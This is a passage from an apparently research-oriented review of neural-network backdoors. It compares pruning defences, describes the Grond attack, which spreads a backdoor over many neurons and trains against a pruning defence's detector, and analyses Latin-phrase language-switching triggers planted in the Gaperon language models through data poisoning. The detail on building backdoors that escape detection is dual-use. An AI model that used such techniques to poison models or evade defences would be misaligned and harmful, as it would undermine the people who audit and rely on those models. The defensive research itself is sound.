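| Label-consistent | 100 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 33.6 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 92.9 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 98.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 1.6 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
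| Input-aware | 97.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bpp | 99.9 | 3.4 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

Adversarial neuron pruning nearly eliminated the BadNets and Blend backdoors while lowering clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left their attack success rates at 72% and 100%, even though it used 5% of the training set as clean data and adversarial neuron pruning used only 1%. These two backdoors were therefore clearly separable from the network's clean behavior, although fine-pruning, the 2018 procedure, failed to separate them.

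No practical method in the table worked against every attack. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger borrows features of the target class, succeeded at least 49% of the time under all four pruning methods. Reconstructive neuron pruning reduced the success rate of Adap-Blend, which gives some poisoned images their correct labels, to 1.6%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. At least with the neurons this ranking selected, pruning failed to separate the backdoor from clean performance.

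Fine-pruning worked on the three attacks in which the attacker controls training and failed on the five that only alter data. Fine-tuning alone removed the same three backdoors and left the other five with attack success rates of 44% or more. Pruning dormant neurons first made little difference, and attack success was higher with pruning for six of the eight attacks. The comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuning had only 1% of the training data. Still, these results don't seem to show that ordinary poisoning puts backdoors in active neurons while the more elaborate attacks put them in dormant ones.

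Fine-pruning's successes are therefore weak evidence about whether backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images, since retraining may have removed the backdoor. Its failures are also hard to interpret, because the backdoor neurons may have been active on clean images, they may have been dormant but in an earlier layer, or the defender may have stopped pruning too soon. Retraining can even strengthen a backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, *Pre-activation Distributions* reports that fine-tuning alone raised the success rate of Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, from 81% to 92%.

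A more direct test would rank neurons across every layer by their activation on clean images, delete them without retraining, and compare the result with another ranking at the same loss of clean accuracy. None of these benchmarks does this. The newer methods show that a defender can separate many backdoors without looking for inactive neurons, but their papers do not report how active the deleted neurons were on clean images.

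### Why the benchmarks disagree

Published results for fine-pruning differ so much that whether it seems to work can depend on the benchmark. All figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the clean accuracy lost in the WaNet test, in percentage points.

| Source | Clean data used | BadNets success | Blend success | WaNet success | Accuracy lost, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
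| Xu and colleagues | 5% | 71.7 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 1% | 25.3 | 76.4 | 69.7 | 11.6 |
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | 1% | 15.1 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 7.3 |
| Wu and Wang | 1% | 5.3 | 65.4 | not tested | not tested |
| *Pre-activation Distributions* | 1% | 3.0 | 90.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Xu and colleagues found that WaNet was easy to remove and BadNets was hard, while Li, Jiang and Yi found the reverse. Neither the amount of clean data nor the share of poisoned images explains the difference. *Pre-activation Distributions* used 1% clean data and poisoned 10% of the training set, as Li, Jiang and Yi did, but it reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 1%.

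Clean accuracy (last column) fell by 2 points or less in the two benchmarks where fine-pruning removed WaNet, but by 7 to 12 points where it failed. The larger drops suggest that retraining hadn't repaired the damage from pruning. Since retraining alone can remove WaNet, poor retraining would explain both the lost accuracy and the surviving backdoor. If so, the 70% figure depends mostly on the retraining settings and has little to do with where the backdoor sits.

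Results for the newer methods also vary between papers. Channel Lipschitz pruning left BadNets with a 49% success rate in Xu and colleagues' tests but 1.3% in Li, Jiang and Yi's. Reconstructive neuron pruning left Blend at 58% in Xu and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.3% in the paper that introduced the method. Adversarial neuron pruning was the most consistent against these two attacks, reducing BadNets to between 0.5% and 3.5% and Blend to between 0.3% and 5% across all five papers. It is less reliable against other attacks. *Pre-activation Distributions* reports that 86% of attacks still succeeded after adversarial neuron pruning when the BadNets attacker shifted every class to the next one instead of using a single target.

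### Smaller doses of poison

Most of these networks were trained on many poisoned examples, which may make their backdoors unusually easy to separate. Li, Jiang and Yi varied the number of poisoned images in a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and applied magnitude-based pruning each time.

| Poisoned images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy lost |
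|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 99.1% | 10.4% | 6.6 points |
| 500 | 98.9% | 3.3% | 4.2 points |
| 2,500 | 100% | 0.4% | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 | 100% | 0.5% | 0.3 points |

The attack worked almost perfectly at every poisoning rate, but removing it reduced clean accuracy far more when the rate was low. Perhaps training does not dedicate neurons to a rare trigger, and the backdoor relies on neurons already in use. Min and colleagues' plots, in which triggered and clean images stayed mixed at low poisoning rates, are consistent with this explanation. The ranking may also get worse when the backdoor changes the weights less, so that the defender deletes more of the wrong neurons. Deleting neurons by their actual trigger-activated change at each poisoning rate would help to tell these explanations apart.

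Li, Lyu and colleagues report the same weakness in reconstructive neuron pruning when the attacker poisons 1% of the data or less, and they attribute it to backdoor neurons hidden among clean ones. Attackers have good reason to poison so little of the data, because fewer altered images are harder to notice.

### Low attack success without removal

All these results rely on attack success rate with the original trigger, but a backdoor can remain even when that trigger no longer changes the label. If a repair to the network from the start of this section halves the weight that connects h3 to the score for B, a triggered input of class A scores 4 for A and 3 for B. Attack success is then zero, and clean inputs still get the right answers, but h3 responds to the trigger as before. A stronger trigger that adds 6 instead of 3 raises h3 to 9, which contributes 4.5 to the score for B, so the network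 answers B again.

Attackers already use this kind of adjustment. According to Xu and colleagues, Adap-Blend applies a stronger trigger when the model is in use than during training. A defender who tests a repaired network only with the training trigger would not see how the network responds to the stronger one.

Deleting a neuron leaves nothing of it to reactivate, but the rest of the backdoor may remain. One of Wu and Wang's experiments may illustrate this. They stopped learning the masks after only 20 steps, then deleted neurons in order of their mask values. Attack success was down to 6% with 4% of the neurons deleted, but it rose again once they had deleted more than 10%.

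Deleting neurons cannot create a new backdoor, so part of the old one may have survived, suppressed by clean neurons until later deletions removed them. Tan and Shokri saw a similar effect when deleting clean neurons left the backdoor signal relatively stronger. But a badly damaged network may also start giving the attacker's label to many kinds of images, which would raise attack success without a backdoor. Running the same images without the trigger would distinguish the two cases, because the trigger would make the attacker's label more common only if a backdoor had survived.

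## Grond, an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons

The newer pruning methods find a backdoor's neurons in different ways, but they all work only if those neurons are few enough to delete. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied many of the results above, built an attack called Grond to violate that condition. Grond mainly tests localization rather than dormancy. The attacker trains the network and gives the victim the finished model, and so controls the data, the training procedure and the final weights.

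### How the training works

Grond's trigger is the same faint pattern for every image. The attacker computes it on a separate clean network, searching for the pattern that most often makes that network predict the target class. The attacker then adds the pattern to some training images of that class without changing their labels.

A network that has never seen a small patch like the BadNets trigger has no detector for it, so training has to build one and connect it strongly to the target class. Grond's pattern resembles features that the network learns for the clean task, so training only has to strengthen existing responses. This should require less conspicuous changes.

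The second part of the attack is an extra training step, which Xu and colleagues call adversarial backdoor injection. After every pass through the training data, the attacker calculates the bound that channel Lipschitz pruning uses to find sensitive neurons. If a neuron's bound is far above its layer's average, the attacker overwrites its weights with the layer's mean weights. If this weakens the backdoor, the next pass rebuilds it, and the attacker again overwrites any neuron that has become too sensitive. After many rounds, many neurons should each contribute a little to the remaining backdoor.

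### Spreading is different from sharing

A backdoor can use many neurons without using any that the clean task needs. In the original three-neuron network, a clean input of class A has the activations (2, 1, 0), and the trigger adds 3 to h3. Suppose 300 neurons replace h3, each inactive on clean inputs and each adding 0.01 to the score for B when the trigger is present. The network's output is the same, but each neuron's trigger-activated change (how far the trigger moves its output) is 0.01 instead of 3. The defender has to delete more than 200 of the 300 neurons to restore the answer A, but deleting them does not reduce clean accuracy.

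Now suppose the 300 neurons instead split the work of h2, which recognizes class B, and the trigger adds 0.01 to each. If the defender deletes a fraction p of them, a triggered input of class A scores 2 for A and 4(1 − p) for B, so the backdoor fails when p exceeds one half. A clean input of class B scores 1 for A and 2(1 − p) for B, so the network also starts to misclassify it when p exceeds one half.

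The trigger-activated changes are identical in the two networks, so a low, flat profile of these changes is evidence that a backdoor is spread over many neurons, but not that it shares neurons with clean features.

### Do any neurons stand out?

In Xu and colleagues' plots of trigger-activated change, the network backdoored with Grond had hardly any of the prominent neurons seen in the other backdoored networks.

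*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Grond paper, measures this. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The last column is an average over the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Each neuron's value is the ratio of its trigger-activated change to the change that the same trigger causes in a clean network, multiplied by the neuron's Lipschitz bound.

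| Network | Attack success (%) | Highest trigger-activated change | Highest Lipschitz bound | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets | 100 | 3.90 | 6.59 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 3.05 | 6.49 | 3.68 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 10.7 | 6.33 | 9.30 |
| Bpp | 99.8 | 8.50 | 9.42 | 21.0 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 6.23 | 7.37 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 2.43 | 3.60 | 1.87 |

Grond has the lowest value in every column, but the gap in trigger-activated change is not reliable. When 15 Grond networks were trained with different seeds and target classes, their values on this measure overlapped with those of 28 networks carrying BadNets, Blend, WaNet or Bpp. The Lipschitz bound and the combined score were lower in all 15 Grond networks than in any of the 28. The Lipschitz result is less impressive because the training step directly suppresses that bound.

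The combined score also has a weakness, because one large response and many small ones can give the same average over neurons. DFBA, an attack that runs the backdoor through a single neuron per layer, had a trigger-activated change of 413 but a combined score of 10.2, lower than that of BadNets. Grond's low score is consistent with a trigger that doesn't change activations much more in the backdoored network than in a clean one, but it is weak evidence of how evenly the backdoor is distributed across neurons.

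The Grond network's highest Lipschitz bound is also 41% lower than the clean network's. Tajalli and colleagues found a similar gap on two of their other three datasets. The training step may thus leave its own trace, an unusually small number of sensitive neurons.

### Pruning and fine-tuning results

The next table shows the effect of nine defenses on Grond on CIFAR-10, again with ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning. The last column gives attack success for AdvDoor, an earlier attack that Xu and colleagues ran with the same trigger and target class but without the extra training step.

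| Defense | Clean accuracy, Grond (%) | Attack success, Grond (%) | Attack success, AdvDoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.1 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 91.4 | 94.0 | 28.8 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 93.3 | 87.9 | 6.1 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 91.8 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.8 | 94.3 | 68.7 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 92.0 | 80.1 | 1.2 |
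| Adversarial unlearning | 90.4 | 93.9 | 17.0 |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Trigger unlearning | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100 |

Adversarial unlearning searches for input changes that mislead the network and trains the network to resist them. Trigger unlearning reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

No defense reduced Grond's attack success rate below 80%. Of the pruning results, the one for channel Lipschitz pruning is the least informative, because the attacker had trained against the ranking that method uses to choose neurons. Adversarial neuron pruning and reconstructive neuron pruning choose neurons differently, so their failures are better evidence that no small group of neurons carried the backdoor.

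AdvDoor withstood fine-pruning, feature shift tuning and trigger unlearning about as well as Grond did, so the trigger may explain why those three defenses failed. Grond's extra step probably explains why it fared better against sharpness-aware fine-tuning, adversarial unlearning and the other three pruning methods. AdvDoor is a useful comparison, though not a strict ablation.

The attack also worked against three of the defenses on two larger problems, traffic signs (GTSRB) and 200 classes of ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, in percent.

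| Defense | Grond, ImageNet | AdvDoor, ImageNet | Grond, GTSRB | AdvDoor, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 / 94.1 | 80.7 / 100 | 95.8 / 95.4 | 95.8 / 100 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 79.1 / 95.1 | 79.5 / 98.9 | 93.8 / 71.8 | 93.9 / 32.3 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 76.9 / 87.8 | 74.0 / 61.3 | 93.1 / 94.3 | 92.7 / 38.2 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 80.3 / 93.8 | 77.9 / 100 | 91.3 / 93.2 | 90.1 / 66.4 |

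On ImageNet, the same trigger resisted two of the three defenses at least as well without the extra step as with it, so the ImageNet results add little evidence for spreading. The traffic-sign results are closer to those on CIFAR-10.

Grond's strength varies across datasets and architectures. Without any defense, Tajalli and colleagues measured attack success of only 59% on CIFAR-100, 76% on Tiny-ImageNet and 60% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Some defenses also worked on other architectures. Xu and colleagues report that sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced attack success on a DenseNet-121 to 17% when the attacker had computed the trigger on the same architecture, and to 24% when the trigger came from a ResNet-18.

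### Separating the training step from the trigger

Xu and colleagues also added the training step to existing attacks and then applied adversarial neuron pruning. BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend all survived pruning much better with the step than without it. The step generally did not affect clean accuracy or attack success without a defense.

The BadNets result is the most useful here because its trigger is a small patch with no particular connection to the target class. The step can therefore make a backdoor harder to prune even when the trigger isn't built from clean features. This favors spreading as the explanation, although training could also have pushed the BadNets backdoor onto neurons that the clean task uses.

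WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack gained only a little. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks change the image so slightly that they need a few strongly responding neurons to work. But faintness alone can't explain the small gains, because Grond's trigger is about as faint as WaNet's. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured an average Euclidean change of 1.6 for Grond and 1.4 for WaNet. Perhaps a faint trigger can work without strongly responding neurons only if it acts on features that the network already has.

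The choice of trigger also affects attack success when the training step stays the same. With random noise as the trigger, attack success was 1% even without a defense. With adversarial patterns computed separately for each image, it was 69%, and sharpness-aware fine-tuning lowered that to 25%. On a small InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, a trigger computed on the same architecture still succeeded 90% of the time after sharpness-aware fine-tuning, but one computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded only 2% of the time. Computing the trigger on the same architecture gave no such advantage on DenseNet-121.

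Two results suggest that Grond's trigger relies on a learned backdoor and isn't just a pattern that fools any network. The distinction matters because, if there were no backdoor, the failure to prune it would be no surprise. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of Imagenette, the trigger succeeded less than 2% of the time, so the pattern did almost nothing in a network that had barely learned it. After adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to fool it, a ResNet-18 classified 62% of images correctly under attacks tailored to each image, yet Grond's one fixed pattern still worked 90% of the time.

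### Fine-tuning and the 2018 argument

Liu and colleagues argued in 2018 that a backdoor sharing neurons with the clean task is vulnerable to clean retraining, because those neurons receive gradient. Grond's trigger seems to draw on clean features, yet ordinary fine-tuning left its attack success at 94% with 5% poisoning and 83% with 0.5%. The same fine-tuning reduced WaNet's attack success to 1%, so it was strong enough to remove at least one backdoor.

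If Grond shares neurons with the target class, we would expect it to survive, given the direction of the gradient. The target class on CIFAR-10 is "bird". Training on clean birds strengthens the features that identify birds, which also strengthens a trigger made from those features. In the earlier notation, g_clean · g_backdoor would be positive. Attack success did rise slightly after fine-pruning, feature shift tuning and trigger unlearning, but it fell after ordinary fine-tuning, sharpness-aware fine-tuning and adversarial unlearning. Xu and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

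Spreading could protect the backdoor from sharpness-aware fine-tuning in a different way. That method has its largest effect on neurons with unusually large weights, and the training step leaves few of them. When Xu and colleagues recorded how much the method changed each neuron, a handful of neurons in the BadNets network changed far more than the rest. The changes in Grond's network were smaller, and no small group of neurons stood out.

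When the attack kept its training step but used mislabeled images from any class as the poison, sharpness-aware fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 0% at 5% poisoning and to 47% at 1%, but barely reduced it at 0.5%. Neither spreading the backdoor over many neurons nor sharing neurons with clean features obviously explains this pattern.

### Pruning with the real trigger

The paper's most demanding test gives the defender the trigger. Deleting the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change removed ten other backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy. For Grond, the same procedure lowered clean accuracy more, and Xu and colleagues concluded that its backdoor neurons are not easy to distinguish from clean ones.

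This is evidence that even a very good ranking of neurons does not separate the backdoor from clean features, and weaker evidence that the two share neurons. If the backdoor were spread over neurons that clean inputs never use, as in the first network with 300 neurons, deleting them would not have reduced clean accuracy. However, when the scores are nearly flat, a defender who deletes enough neurons will eventually delete useful ones by accident, and there is no comparison with random deletion. Accuracy for each class would also help, because if the trigger works through bird features, deletion should mainly reduce accuracy on birds.

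The paper therefore directly measures how the backdoor is spread over neurons, through how much the trigger changes each neuron and whether any neurons stand out. It does not measure how active the high-scoring neurons are on clean images, or whether resetting them on a triggered image restores the right label.

A second adaptive defense added random noise to the batch normalization layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94% to 84%, while attack success rose to almost 100%. This is consistent with a backdoor spread over many neurons, although a network damaged by noise may also start giving the target label to images without the trigger.

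Even a thinly spread backdoor may be easy to see when a defender looks at many neurons together. Suppose the trigger shifts each of N neurons by d, and each neuron varies independently on clean inputs with standard deviation s. Along the direction that adds all N neurons, the shift is Nd and the standard deviation is √N · s, so the trigger stands out by

√N · d / s

standard deviations. With 300 neurons, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in each becomes more than four in the sum. Tajalli and colleagues measured the distance between clean and triggered representations along the directions that best separate them. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Grond scored 1.82, compared with 1.83 for WaNet and 2.01 for BadNets. By that measure it was hardly better hidden than ordinary backdoors.

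### An attacker who supplies only data

Xu and colleagues also tried to protect the backdoor from pruning with poisoned data alone, without the extra training step. They added the trigger to a few images of every other class, keeping the true labels, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. The version with the highest attack success worked 91% of the time before any defense and 6% of the time after channel Lipschitz pruning. Weakening the link further lowered both rates, so in these experiments protecting the backdoor from pruning required control over training.

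## Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon language models

Unlike Grond's creators, the Gaperon team inserted backdoors only by changing the training data and did nothing to hide them inside the network, so training determined where they formed. Because the team also published the models and the triggers, researchers can trace how each backdoor works.

Gaperon is a family of French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, built at Inria, a French research institute. Later papers call the smallest model 1B. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe poisoning the pre-training data, the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from which the models learned to predict the next token. Each poisoned document started in English and switched to French after a fixed phrase of three Latin words, or to German after a different phrase. They used 25,600 poisoned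 documents for each language, and the models saw each one only once.

The table gives the size of each model and the share of 1,000 new English documents on which the trigger switched the language.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 512 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 40 | 1,280 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

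The German trigger works almost as well as the French one, although German makes up less than 1% of the training text and French 24% to 39%.

### Heads, the residual stream and patching

The Gaperon models are transformers, which keep one vector for each token in the text. This vector is called the residual stream because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. In the 8B model, it has 4,096 entries. Each layer first adds the output of attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones using 32 heads that work in parallel. The layer then adds the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The MLP contains the neurons in the usual sense, 14,336 of them per layer in the 8B model. The model predicts the next token from the final vector of the last token.

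Activation patching tests which of these components carry a signal. The experimenter runs the model on a triggered prompt and on a prompt with a corrupted trigger, then repeats the second run with one component's activation copied from the first. If the output moves toward French, that component carries some of the signal. Resetting h2 to its untriggered value in the three-neuron network is the same operation in reverse.

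### Trigger heads and language heads

In February 2026, an Inria team that included some of the models' creators used patching to compare two sets of attention heads. To find the trigger heads, the team averaged each head's activation over prompts with the real trigger, inserted that average into prompts with a fake trigger, and recorded the change in the log probability of the output.

The team identified language heads with a similar experiment that used no triggers. The team took a passage that continued in, say, French, and ran it once after French text and once after English text. A head counted as a language head if copying its activation from the first run into the second made the French continuation much more probable.

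The team then took the ten strongest heads from each experiment and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share x heads, the index is

J = x / (20 − x).

Across the three model sizes, the index for trigger heads and language heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. This means the two lists of ten heads had between three and six heads in common, since three shared heads give 3/17 = 0.18 and six give 6/14 = 0.43.

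Two random lists would share 100/k heads on average, where k is the number of heads in the model. That is about 0.2 heads for the 1B model and 0.1 for the 8B model. The expected index is about 0.010 for the 1B model, 0.005 for the 8B model and 0.004 for the 24B model. Random lists would share three or more heads about once in 1,700 tries in the 1B model and once in 13,000 in the 8B model.

However, uniformly random heads are a weak baseline, because the heads in both lists are concentrated in certain parts of the network. In the 8B model, most trigger heads lie in the upper third of the layers, and the language heads also lie in later layers. The overlap is still far above what we would expect if both lists were drawn at random from the upper third alone. In that case, the expected index would rise to 0.016, and three shared heads would occur about once in 500 tries.

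If only 50 heads had much influence on the output in general, two random lists of ten from that pool would share two heads on average and three or more almost a third of the time. Overlap at the bottom of the reported range could then plausibly be due to chance, though overlap at the top would still be unlikely. The ten strongest heads for some task unrelated to language would therefore be a better baseline than random heads.

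The team repeated the language experiment with Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger. They found mostly the same heads, so the language heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. In the 8B model, the index for pairs of natural languages ranged from 0.33 to 0.66, or five to eight shared heads. By this measure, a trigger shares somewhat fewer heads with its target language than two languages share with each other.

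French overlapped least with the other languages. The team suggests that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models some heads that specialize in it.

### What a list of ten heads leaves out

The index counts heads but ignores how much each contributes, so a list of ten could describe an effect produced almost entirely by two heads or one shared by a hundred. In the team's plots for the French trigger in the 8B model, the scale for single heads runs to 0.3 in log probability, while the scale for patching the whole residual stream at one token runs to 4. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the ten heads may well account for a modest part of the effect. The team acknowledges that the 1B results for French are also noisy, so some of the heads listed may be there by chance.

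A head is also a larger unit than a neuron. In the 8B model, each head produces 128 numbers, and it can use some combinations of them for the trigger and others for ordinary French. Suppose h2 and h3 in the three-neuron network belonged to one head, and clean inputs of class B used h2 while the trigger used h3. The head would appear on both lists and the index would be 1, even though the backdoor and the clean task shared no neurons. The overlap is good evidence that the two tasks use some of the same heads, but much weaker evidence that they share neurons or directions within those heads.

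Patching also tests only whether a head can restore a behavior. Deleting the head tests whether the behavior needs it, and for the French trigger in the 8B model the results are mostly negative. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that restoring the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the French signal on average. In preliminary tests, however, zeroing that output or knocking out individual heads did not meaningfully suppress the trigger. They suggest that layer 17 may be important only for some prompts, since its effect varied widely. Other heads might also compensate for the missing ones, especially in a model that has learned so much French. By contrast, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* found sparse backdoor heads in other language models, about 3% of all heads.

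### The French trigger's path through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger from the input to the output. They measured the French signal by the difference d between the average logit of a set of common French tokens and that of a set of English ones. The effect of restoring a component is then

recovery = 100 × (d_patched − d_corrupt) / (d_clean − d_corrupt),

where "clean" means the intact triggered prompt, not an input without the trigger. The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 after they replaced it with random noise. If restoring one component raised the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, for example, its recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or 63%.

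In the early layers, mainly layers 3 to 7 (counting from zero), attention heads combine the nine tokens of the Latin phrase into the vector of its last token. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the signal, and the ten strongest heads together recover 20% to 25%. Because the heads that recognize the trigger are individually weak, a list of the ten strongest heads in the whole network, most of them in late layers, would probably miss them.

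The tokens within each Latin word have to be in the right order, but the words can mostly be rearranged. Five of the six word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. When Kulumba and colleagues scrambled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favored French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The early layers seem to assemble each word first and then add the three together.

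The signal then passes through the middle layers at the position of the last trigger token. Corrupting that position at any single layer removed the French signal. Kulumba and colleagues found no MLP in layers 8 to 30 that strengthened the signal. The last MLP, in layer 31, turned it into high scores for French words and accounted for about 63% of the total effect.

These percentages depend partly on how the experimenters corrupt the trigger. When they replaced its tokens with common English words instead of noise, recovery at layer 3 was 47% rather than 1%. The two methods agreed within about three percentage points from layer 7 onward, including at the last MLP.

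### Does the signal have its own direction?

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer, a simple classifier that uses the residual stream to estimate whether the text is French. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to one only at the end. Corrupting the last trigger token in those layers still stopped the switch, so the signal was present even though the probes did not detect it. The researchers interpret this to mean that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction.

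The paper gives a reason to doubt the geometric evidence. To define the natural French direction, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the vector of each of 30 English sentences from that of its French translation and averaged the differences. These differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal was hardest to detect, they varied so much in direction that their average was not a stable axis against which to measure orthogonality. Kulumba and colleagues therefore rely mainly on their patching results. Orthogonality would be weak evidence even with a stable axis, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.016 in magnitude.

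The probes are also limited because they learned to recognize text that is already in French. A triggered prompt is English text with a Latin phrase at the end, and only the continuation will be French, so a probe that labels the prompt English may be right about the text so far. Kulumba and colleagues did not test an English prompt that asks for a French translation, which would be a closer comparison. The model could use the same internal signal for "continue in French" in both cases, and these probes might miss it in both.

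*LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study by the same group, does include translation requests. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j.

Here b is a constant vector, each d_j is a direction called a feature, and h_j is how strongly that feature is active. The researchers looked for features that are active on the last token of a trigger but not on translation requests or on a sample of the pre-training mix, which contains a lot of ordinary French.

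The study's strongest autoencoder for French was trained on layer 15 of the 8B model. Its best such feature had an F1 score of 0.9989 for the French trigger, while the best features of some other layer 15 autoencoders reached 1.0. F1 combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of triggers detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. With 5,000 triggered prompts, a score of 0.9989 implies only about 11 errors in total, against a control sample of roughly 100 million tokens. The same feature was also that autoencoder's best detector for the German trigger, with the same score. So the middle of the network contains a direction that is almost silent on ordinary text, including French, and responds to both triggers. It resembles a dormant neuron, except that it is a combination of many entries in the residual stream.

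The researchers had raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data to about 1%, which probably helped it learn a feature specific to them. The result still shows that the model's own activations distinguish triggers from other text, because otherwise no direction could be this selective.

In layer 31, at the end of the network, the best feature for the French trigger fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. That implies about 20,000 activations on control tokens, compared with a handful for the layer 15 feature. The layer 31 feature mostly promotes common French words. By this layer, the trigger's signal seems to have merged with the model's ordinary process for choosing French words.

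These results are compatible with the overlap between trigger heads and language heads, because a head can take part in both tasks while reading or writing different directions for each. The model appears to recognize the trigger in its early layers, carry the result partly in a separate direction, and produce French with components it also uses for ordinary French.

The two studies differ somewhat on where the switch happens, though. The February team found its strongest heads mostly in the upper third of the 8B model, while Kulumba and colleagues found little constructive contribution between layer 8 and the last layer, apart from an unstable one from layer 17. One of the heads that mattered for both triggers in the February experiments is in layer 17, so the studies agree at least on that layer. They corrupted the trigger in different ways, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

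The role of the last MLP is also limited evidence of sharing. Every prediction passes through that MLP, so the trigger and ordinary French necessarily both use it. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it processes the two signals indiscriminately, but they patched its whole output and did not test its neurons separately. The MLP has 14,336 neurons, so the trigger could in principle raise the scores of French words through neurons that ordinary French rarely uses.

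### What removing the signal costs

Kulumba and colleagues could stop the trigger completely by corrupting the vector of its last token, but this often damaged the output. When they used random noise, 6 of the 10 outputs they inspected contained repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags. Using common English words instead removed about 95% of the French signal and generally kept the model coherent. They warn, however, that either method can produce nonsense, which they think happens because the trigger's signal travels together with the natural-language signal.

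Such damage is weak evidence about whether the trigger shares its direction with ordinary French. The vector at that position also contains information the model needs to choose a sensible next word, and corrupting the vector destroys that information along with the trigger's direction. Removing only the trigger's direction would be a fairer test. Kulumba and colleagues leave open whether that direction can be separated from the natural French one, and they did not measure the damage to the model's French at scale.

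*LLM Forensics* comes closer to such a test. In the layer 15 run described above, the researchers replaced the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction and then zeroed up to ten trigger-related features. The table gives the language of the model's continuations on 100 triggered prompts.

| Trigger | Target language, before zeroing | Target language, after zeroing | English, after zeroing |
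|---|---|---|---|
| French | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | 92% | 0% | 97% |

One feature accounted for 67 points of the 79-point drop in the French rate. The trigger's effect therefore depends on very few directions at this layer. This supports localization, but in directions rather than in neurons or heads. Features in the attention output of the same layer detected the trigger just as well, but zeroing them lowered the French rate by at most two points.

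These figures don't establish how much removing the features harms the model's writing. A language classifier labeled the continuations, which doesn't measure the quality of the English. The researchers also trained this autoencoder with a target of only one active feature per token, so zeroing that feature may remove most of what the reconstruction preserved about the last trigger token, not just the trigger's signal. They did not report how well the model writes ordinary French with these features removed. If the trigger acts mainly through features as selective as the best detector, removing them should do little harm on text without triggers, where they would be almost inactive.

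Steering tests whether a feature can cause the switch by adding it to a prompt without a trigger. In the same run, one candidate feature made the model continue in French 89% of the time, but none produced German. Autoencoders trained on text without triggers did yield a feature that produced German 93% of the time, so a single direction can be enough, although *LLM Forensics* suggests that the model has seen too little German for that.

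The steering procedure may explain part of the difference, because it scales each feature by an estimate of its highest activation on clean prompts. A feature that fires only on triggers would have an estimate near zero, so steering with it would add almost nothing. If so, the failure to produce German is weak evidence about what a trigger-only feature does at its normal strength.

### Why a language switch may favor reuse

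A backdoor that makes a model write French depends on the model's ability to write French. The poisoned documents contained ordinary French after the trigger, so training only had to connect the Latin phrase to the model's existing components for French grammar and vocabulary, not build a second set. Once the model has written a few French words, those words also make further French likely, with or without the trigger.

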